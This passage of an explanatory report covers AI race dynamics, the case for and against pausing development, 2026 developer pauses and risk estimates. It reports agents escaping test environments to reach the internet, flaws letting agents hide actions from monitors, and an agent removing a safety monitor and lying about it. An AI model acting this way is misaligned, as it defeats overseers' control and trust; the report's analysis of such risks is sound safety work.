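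The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then assign a lower value to both states racing, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They list takeover by a misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a breakdown of society under repeated shocks, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems. Solving alignment would directly remove only the risk of takeover by a misaligned AI. They also argue that much safety research depends on the ability to stop, since learning that a system is dangerous is little use if competitive pressure keeps anyone from holding it back.

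They also doubt that getting ahead would bring so large an advantage. A slight lead may not be enough to dominate, and a large one would be hard to keep. Rivals could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, or steal its models, which leading companies could not protect against the best-resourced state hackers. An AI that rapidly improved itself might open up a large lead, but it would also be more likely to escape its owner's control, and then no state would have the advantage.

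In the last row the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best by doing what the other does. It is named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* exceeds one-third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so this threshold is just an illustration.

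The table also shows where their argument is weakest. In the third row, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a cautious state would still race. The case against racing therefore depends on the gains from cooperation in the last row, and on whether states can achieve them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They call such certainty unrealistic and argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race. In 2025 they did not think a race between states had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge AI and researchers still moved between countries.

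In a recent essay, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, reaches a similar conclusion with different numbers. He supposes a 50 per cent chance of extinction if one's own country rushes to build superintelligence, 60 per cent if the rival gets there first, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If the rival is going to rush, rushing too lowers the risk and leads to a better outcome if humanity survives. If the rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points.

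Whether the extra risk is worth taking depends on how much a country dislikes its rival winning. Suppose the country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at *v*, and a world in which both went slowly at halfway between the last two. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and going slowly together is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, which is higher if *v* is above about 0.11. In terms of the race model, the country would prefer to rush only if its enmity were above about 0.89, meaning it saw the rival's victory as almost as bad as extinction.

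*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), a much-discussed essay by an AI forecasting researcher, uses a two-player game to show how a developer's best choice changes with the danger. Each player has ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. In the dangerous version, there is also a 50 per cent chance that any building destroys everything. On average, a player who builds alone then loses 1 unit, and each player loses 6 if both build. A player who holds back while the other builds loses all 10. If neither builds, neither loses anything, so each does best by copying the other. This holds when the chance of doom is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below that range a player should always build, and above it a player should never build. The thresholds depend on Grace's invented stakes, and she points out that extinction would be far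 worse than losing ten times the cost of building.

These games assume that both sides agree about the risk, and Carlsmith doubts that they will. A government or company that does not believe in the danger will rush regardless of what others do, and it would not want a mutual slowdown. Extreme hostility can also lead a developer to rush. Armstrong and colleagues excluded enmity above 1, but *Pause from behind losing heroically*, an essay on whether trailing developers should pause, considers a trailing developer who thinks the leader is so evil that an AI takeover would be better. The danger itself would give that developer a reason to race as hard as possible. Better information about the risk could change the mind of a developer who doubts it, but not of one who prefers an AI takeover to the leader winning.

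### Should anyone slow down on purpose?

Carlsmith and Grace both want humanity to be able to slow AI development if safety requires it, which Carlsmith calls building the brakes. If the next system would kill everyone unless researchers had more time, he says, refusing ever to slow down amounts to a plan to die. Supporting the ability to slow down does not commit him to using it immediately. He prefers rules that set a safety standard for each new level of capability to a single long pause. Under such rules, development could continue once developers met the standard.

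Grace argues that slowing a technology is more normal than people in AI assume. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. Biologists halted some early recombinant DNA experiments and then agreed on rules for continuing. Nearly all countries that never signed a joint agreement have still refrained from cloning humans. She also thinks that economic forces are weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These examples show that restraint is possible, but in few of them was the prize for succeeding first as large as people expect it to be for advanced AI.

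Delay could also do harm, since safe and powerful AI might cure diseases and reduce other dangers. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is around 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year's delay is worth it if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by enough, with the threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks delay would probably achieve this for at least the first few years, when the easiest safety research remains to be done, but finds it much less clear for decades. Philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, concluded that a delay of a few years could be worthwhile but one of a decade or more generally would not.

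#### Unused computing power

One of Rohin Shah's two objections in the discussion of Grace's essay was that slowing down builds up an "overhang". If companies stop training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, somebody can make a sudden leap once the restriction ends, and a misaligned system would have more resources to use for a takeover. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a two-year halt would allow an eightfold jump in effective computing power, even with no new chips. Developers would gain two years for research, but they could then skip the intermediate systems in which faults might have shown up early.

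Christiano made a related argument for continuing to improve AI systems. He thought that holding back a useful training method would make people underestimate what AI could do and make later progress faster and more abrupt. Conjecture, an AI safety company, called this reasoning dangerous in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that because progress compounds, a small early push brings the deadline for solving alignment considerably closer, and that small pushes from many researchers would add up to a large one.

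The overhang objection is strongest against a complete halt that ends suddenly. Even after a halt, rules like those Carlsmith prefers could make developers go through the intermediate levels one at a time. Slower training would also reduce investment in chips and the number of experiments that improve algorithms, so the overhang would grow more slowly than current trends suggest. The objection hardly applies to pacing, which skips no intermediate systems.

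#### Holding back the careful

Shah's other objection was that a slowdown would mostly restrain the companies that least need it. Public pressure might lead to limits on companies that say they are building AGI, many of which have safety teams, while others avoid the limits by saying they only make powerful tools. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argued that campaigners would mainly slow down the United States, and that criticizing companies would discourage the friendliest and most careful developers.

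This objection applies fully to a company that slows down alone. Carlsmith distinguishes a leader that uses up its lead on safety work from a company that drops out of the race. The leader gains only as much time as it is ahead, which may be a few months, and the company that drops out leaves the danger to whoever continues. Dropping out could still help. In one of Grace's models, a player whose opponent puts everything into speed should put everything into safety, even if that means giving up any chance of winning, because half of that work also makes the opponent's AI safer. She chose the numbers to show that intuitions about racing can mislead, and the result would change if the opponent ignored the research.

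Laws can avoid the problem if they apply to every company and define dangerous systems by what they can do, whatever their makers call them. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such laws within a single country. The FDA approves medicines without making them, and an AI regulator could likewise check each company's case for safety while the companies kept their secrets and kept competing.

#### Authoritarian states

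The hardest objection to slowing down is that if democracies do so, an authoritarian state might take the lead. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. Domestic rules could make a democracy lose its lead, and an international agreement might give an authoritarian state time to catch up. Grace replies that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China has a great opportunity to propose that both slow down. She also notes that very different countries have often reached similar views on dangerous technologies. For example, China imprisoned the scientist who edited the genes of human babies, although a country willing to allow such work might have gained from it.

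An agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Governments can monitor computing power relatively easily, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide. Better algorithms are much harder to detect. If the computing power needed really does halve every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. AI doing the research could shorten these times, while a shortage of computing power for experiments could lengthen them.

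Even under a well-policed agreement, it would be hard to decide when development could continue. International inspectors would need to see how a system works to judge whether it is safe, and each government would expect its secrets to reach its rivals through them. Sharing everything would remove that problem, but the leader would have to give up its lead. One country or a single joint project could impose the rules instead, but Carlsmith worries that this would concentrate too much power. Searching the world thoroughly for secret algorithm research would also require a frightening amount of surveillance.

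For these reasons he doubts that governments could sustain a pause for decades. But he thinks a large coalition that controlled computing power could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building an AI able to end the world. That would be long enough for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but probably too short for Yudkowsky and Soares, who would stop work on superintelligence until people had made themselves intelligent enough to align it. Carlsmith expects this enhancement would take more than a decade.

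## What did developers do when warning signs appeared in 2026?

Before 2026, three large developers had promised to stop if they could not make their AI safe. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever their capabilities outpaced the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a system that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the risk. The same year, OpenAI said it would halt development at its own "critical" level until it had strong safeguards. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders quoted these promises back to the companies and said it was time to keep them. His letter appears in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

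By then Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. Semafor reported that under the policy Anthropic rewrote in February, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company in a race has reason to set such a condition. But by Amodei's account the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have a large enough lead to pause.

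OpenAI's promise still stood, but its thresholds are high. For AI that improves itself, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards if it had a superhuman research-scientist agent, or if it made a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic was a speedup by a factor of about two, well short of that pace. In *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critic expects a company that reached a factor of five to go on quickly to ten or twenty. The critic would rather halt development when METR's 50 per cent time horizon passes two months, as measured by an independent body. At the November pace, a 40-hour horizon would reach two working months in about eleven months.

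### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's promise was first tested over cyber attacks. In August, a few weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the critical level in that field. It locked the model down, and on 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold until 28 August. thezvi noted at the time that OpenAI was not interested in an extended pause and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, still meant to release Astra soon. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September.

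OpenAI arguably kept its promise, since it halted, strengthened its safeguards and then resumed. But the promise let OpenAI itself decide when the safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations, halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wrote that summer that nobody at a frontier developer could rationally be working on capabilities at that point. He argued that developers were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger made it rational for a company to stop alone, and because its stopping would make it easier for others to follow. He added that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. Thezvi did not yet agree but said he was much less confident than two weeks earlier.

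OpenAI's second pause was broader but followed a smaller incident. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services, and used them to leave their test areas, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these faults and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October. It says the agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit without its monitors detecting them.

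The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Its maintainers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The newspaper also reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

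This second pause is the better evidence for the reassuring argument. OpenAI responded to a contained escape by stopping a large part of its work, and it found real faults during the pause. But the repairs it published were patches, tighter network limits, and better monitoring and shutdown systems, all of which strengthen containment. The pause lasted eleven days, which is enough time to fix a hole in a test environment but probably not to find out why models look for one.

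### A successor withheld

In late September, on the eve of its developer conference, OpenAI also dropped the planned launch of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did worse than expected in safety tests, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Reuters, relaying the same account, said that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. No outside harm had prompted the decision.

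The decision delayed OpenAI's next release by a few weeks. By 17 November, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, was comparing a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Since OpenAI had planned to release 6.1 in October, its customers waited at most about seven weeks for a successor. That may have been long enough to train against a known fault. But the earlier experiments on deception show that it is hard to tell from a better test score whether the model has lost the tendency or learned to recognise the test.

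Withholding the successor also left the original Astra in use, which had its own faults. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay that it said no failure had forced. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described steps the company had taken on its own. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The delay still stood when Rojas reported it on 3 December, and it did not affect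 the models Anthropic already sold.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the model because it wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, not because of an incident or a credible concern about one. The weights are the numbers that define a trained model, which a thief would need to copy. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also now assesses significant changes to its algorithms for safety and monitorability before using them in training, because an improvement can make a model harder to monitor. Only one of the companies' many patches this year had dealt with that problem.

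Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic is delaying only pretraining. Small-scale research continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), so better methods may let the company recover some of the lost time once pretraining starts. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, and it is now holding back new general releases until it is better at flagging misuse. In the documents for its stock market listing that month, Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The delay depends only on the company's own judgement, although Amodei says he will extend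 it if he is not satisfied in January.

The second measure concerns recursive self-improvement. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security work immediately. Amodei compares this kind of delay to the control rods in a nuclear reactor and wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

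A wait sets a minimum length for each cycle in which one model helps build the next. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 cycles a year, however fast the AI works. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four. In Davidson's "foom" example, the doublings came ever faster and the series ended within nine months. If each doubling needed a new model, a 60-day wait would rule that out. A 14-day wait would slow the series only near its end, when each doubling took a few weeks or less. During either wait, an older model could still do capabilities research.

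### What the proposals ask for

In July, employees of AI companies and others signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. In a passage that Sanders quoted in August and thezvi reproduces, they warned that AI development could speed up until people could no longer understand or control the systems it produced. They asked the international community to create the means to slow development later, but did not ask for a pause. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, said that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than the pace at the time. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, signed although he put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 per cent.

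Amodei's position changed during the year. In June he called for frontier models to be rigorously tested, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs are, and for the government to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and the evaluators would check training as well as finished models. He took this idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they regulate. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of these would need government help because competition law may prevent them. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

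His November essay lists five principles for legislation that would apply to companies developing AI at or near the frontier. Mynavi News describes the principles in the most detail.

1. Companies assess the risks before general release, and also before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. They publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed third party tests and audits the models. Authorities can block release, training or internal use under clear procedures if the risk is unacceptable.
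3. Independent evaluators get access close to that of employees.
4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach a given level of capability have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and authorities can stop training or deployment if they do not.

The June proposal concerned release. The November proposal also covers training and internal use, which fits the year's harm, since that occurred in the companies' own tests.

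Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay on the same day, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series, and the test at the first would be monitorability. Amodei would mainly limit how fast AI can improve itself, while OpenAI would limit how capable AI can become before people can monitor it reliably. Both proposals would be of little use unless someone could measure capability across companies.

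### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI had suggested such a measure a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

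log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Lower perplexity is better. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, its log-perplexity is 0.84. Undoing the logarithm gives a perplexity of 2.3, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's ability comes from this training in prediction, and that later stages mainly draw it out. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. He expects more such jumps between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. If the scores use natural logarithms, the drop from 0.99 to 0.68 is equivalent to going from about 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.0.

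According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he fears that as soon as 2027, AI could find many fundamental improvements to pretraining faster than researchers can improve their monitoring methods. He attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to earlier investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. He proposes a common limit, based on perplexity and other measures, that developers would not pass until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

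The measure has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists. Developers test on different data, perplexity does not correspond directly to success at any task, and nobody knows the lowest value a model can reach. The measure also does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Thezvi notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

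Comparing companies is harder still because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and averages a score of 0.80 per token. Another splits it into 125 tokens and predicts the whole passage equally well, but averages 0.64, which looks like a large lead because lower scores are better. Averaging over bytes instead of tokens would give both models the same score. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would bind Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that they had made no specific proposal and could easily adjust for this.

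In a comment on that post, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, objected that a developer could deliberately worsen a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities the developer cared about. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that a developer could easily sabotage it. Stein-Perlman's other objections apply to any limit on finished models. He argued that developers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in place, and that nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. He would rather limit computing power or require a delay before deployment.

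Even so, OpenAI made a real concession by publishing the figures, because competitors can now see where it stands. Microsoft followed with a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. The score is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and tokens. Anthropic had published no figure, and thezvi thinks it may have to wait until 14 December, when the quiet period after its listing ends and securities law restricts it less. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* doubts that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would accept a limit.

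### What rivals did in the meantime

OpenAI complained that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It cited the September pause, which it said came at "a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

Its uncertainty was reasonable, because releases continued throughout the autumn. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google manager Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new frontier models in November. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that both companies said they meant to slow down, not stop.

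The companies did reach one agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed it with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that they would police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it does not guarantee to OpenAI that a rival has stopped when it should. Altman hopes that discussing perplexity will help the companies set the common standards the accord calls for.

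Developers faced few binding rules from outside their companies. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety wrote to the developers. In the letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called the year's incidents a warning shot and urged the developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe. Federal legislation had largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

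### Too much control, or too little

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, accused Amodei of writing rules that would protect Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that when rules target companies that can afford many lawyers, those companies get to write the rules and then shut others out. He added that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

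The first charge is weaker than it sounds, because Amodei's rules would not apply to companies far from the frontier. They might burden a newcomer that got close, but so would a shared limit on capability, which stops anyone from overtaking. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and developers to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they obeyed every rule. A company that wanted only protection would be unlikely to ask for either. The charge about officials is stronger, because an agency able to stop any company's training would hold great power, and a promise of clear procedures only partly answers that worry.

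Others think the proposals are far too mild. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei says stopping is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and its benefits are great. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

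In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks why Amodei believes this and how he would find out if he were wrong. He calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He thinks Anthropic's strategy of leading by example draws rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which does more harm than good if the safety is not good enough. He supports most of the five principles but doubts they are strong enough to constrain companies. Leading companies already test their models, and a company could write a risk report that does little more than satisfy the law. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and kept another for its real decisions. He also says companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic cut much of METR's evidence from the published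 October assessment for a similar reason.

His criticism is more relevant to the fifth condition than Le Pogam's. Rivals can rely on one another's restraint only if someone independent can confirm it, and placing evaluators inside the companies is the most practical way anyone has proposed to do that.

### How long the restraint lasted

The length of each pause matters most in comparison with the lead a company might lose by pausing. Amodei puts the gap between American companies at a few months, and the table uses three months.

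| Act of restraint | What prompted it | Length | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments, April | Too many unchecked environments | About a month | 33% |
| OpenAI pauses training for deployment, August | The break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks | 15% |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A model reached the internet | 11 days | 12% |
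| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Up to 7 weeks, until GPT-6.2 | Up to 54% |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | No incident, by its account | At least 6 weeks | 46% or more |
| Anthropic waits before using a new model for research | No incident | 14 days for each model | 15% |

Of the six pauses, only the one in August followed known damage to another company. The September pause followed an escape that OpenAI says it contained, and the other four came before any harm that the developer knew of and connected with the decision. This is evidence against the claim that developers act only after a disaster, but it supports the reassuring argument less than four out of six suggests, because the list leaves out the times when nobody paused. OpenAI's staff saw agents passing notes and reaching the internet in May, but the company did not stop its tests for good until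 after the attack in July.

No developer gave up its place at the front. The gap with China is wider, and a six-week pause would use up only an eighth to a quarter of the 6 to 12 months that Amodei estimates. As a rough check, Epoch AI's table of models lists Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese model released in June 2026, with about the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, released eight months earlier.

The companies also held back one at a time, and each decided for itself when to resume. An agreement to slow down together would have removed much of the disadvantage that OpenAI complained of, but by early December the companies had agreed only on the voluntary accord. Anthropic has taken six weeks so far, compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

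## How much do foresight and slow progress lower the estimated risk?

Testing, early warnings and pauses of a few weeks all reduce the danger somewhat, and several people have tried to estimate how much remains. Carlsmith's 2021 report is the most explicit attempt. It divides the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as hacking or scientific research.

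1. Arrival: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them (80 per cent).
3. Difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
4. Damage: some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
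5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. Catastrophe: that outcome drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth (95 per cent).

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit every premise. He was unsure of the figure, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. Pessimistic or optimistic values for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

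### What the 5 per cent already includes

Carlsmith had already allowed for competent developers when he chose these numbers. He gave the difficulty premise only 40 per cent partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless a system actively deceives its testers. He gave the damage premise a 35 per cent chance of being false partly because he expects warning shots and thinks people may respond to them. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but still very far from the end of human control, so he thought people might well stop a failure of that size from getting worse, especially if progress is gradual. His worries about competition, however, raised his estimate for the damage premise.

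If difficulty, damage and disempowerment were all certain, his estimate would be 49 per cent. His doubts about these three premises reduce it by a factor of about ten. Not all of that reduction comes from foresight or slow progress, because he also allows that alignment may turn out to be easy.

Changing one premise at a time shows how much each consideration matters.

| Change to Carlsmith's numbers | Possible reason | Total risk |
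|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.1% |
| Difficulty from 40% to 20% | Developers learn to find and remove wrong goals | 2.6% |
| Damage from 65% to 40% | Developers act on early warnings | 3.2% |
| Disempowerment from 40% to 20% | Slow progress leaves time to contain a large failure | 2.6% |
| Damage from 65% to 90% | Competition overrides the warnings | 7.1% |
| Disempowerment from 40% to 80% | Fast progress leaves no time | 10.3% |

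The three reassuring changes together lower the estimated risk to 0.8 per cent, and the two alarming ones raise it to 14 per cent. The reasons in the table are plausible, but the sizes of the changes are invented. Halving the probability of any premise halves the estimate, so the arithmetic cannot show which probability should be lowered.

### How other people filled in the numbers

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith at the time, asked other people to review his report. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for rough probabilities, on the grounds that even these are better than words such as "plausible". *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the results. The reviewers included Garfinkel and Soares, the philosophers David Thorstad and David Wallace, the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked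 at OpenAI. The twelve overall estimates of the risk ranged from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent, with a median of about 3 per cent.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events a year or two ahead. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table gives percentages. Soares's row uses quick figures from his written comments.

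| | Arrival | Incentives | Difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
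| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that do not seek power, so he put only a 15 per cent chance on this being difficult. Aschenbrenner expected that people could correct failures fairly easily, with help from rival AI systems, better cybersecurity and control over computing power, unless progress was explosive or many systems deceived people together over a long period. Kokotajlo replied, in effect, that much of this optimism depends on warning shots, which may fail to appear for many reasons. Lifland thought that listing the steps to catastrophe leads people to neglect how much has to go right for the world to become safe, especially with many developers.

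The superforecasters agreed with Carlsmith more than their overall estimate suggests. Their first four numbers imply a 10 per cent chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and his imply 14 per cent. But he gave such a failure a 40 per cent chance of going on to disempower humanity, and they gave it 5 per cent. They also gave only a 40 per cent chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, a question Carlsmith regards as largely ethical.

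The forecasters' answers are not fully consistent. Their six medians multiply to 0.2 per cent, but they put the overall risk at 1 per cent. They also gave AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2070, but gave Carlsmith's kind of system an 80 per cent chance. If AGI arrives by 2070, they put the chance that it escapes control and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6 per cent. Carlsmith lowered his confidence only a little, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions.

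### Does multiplying six numbers make the risk look too small?

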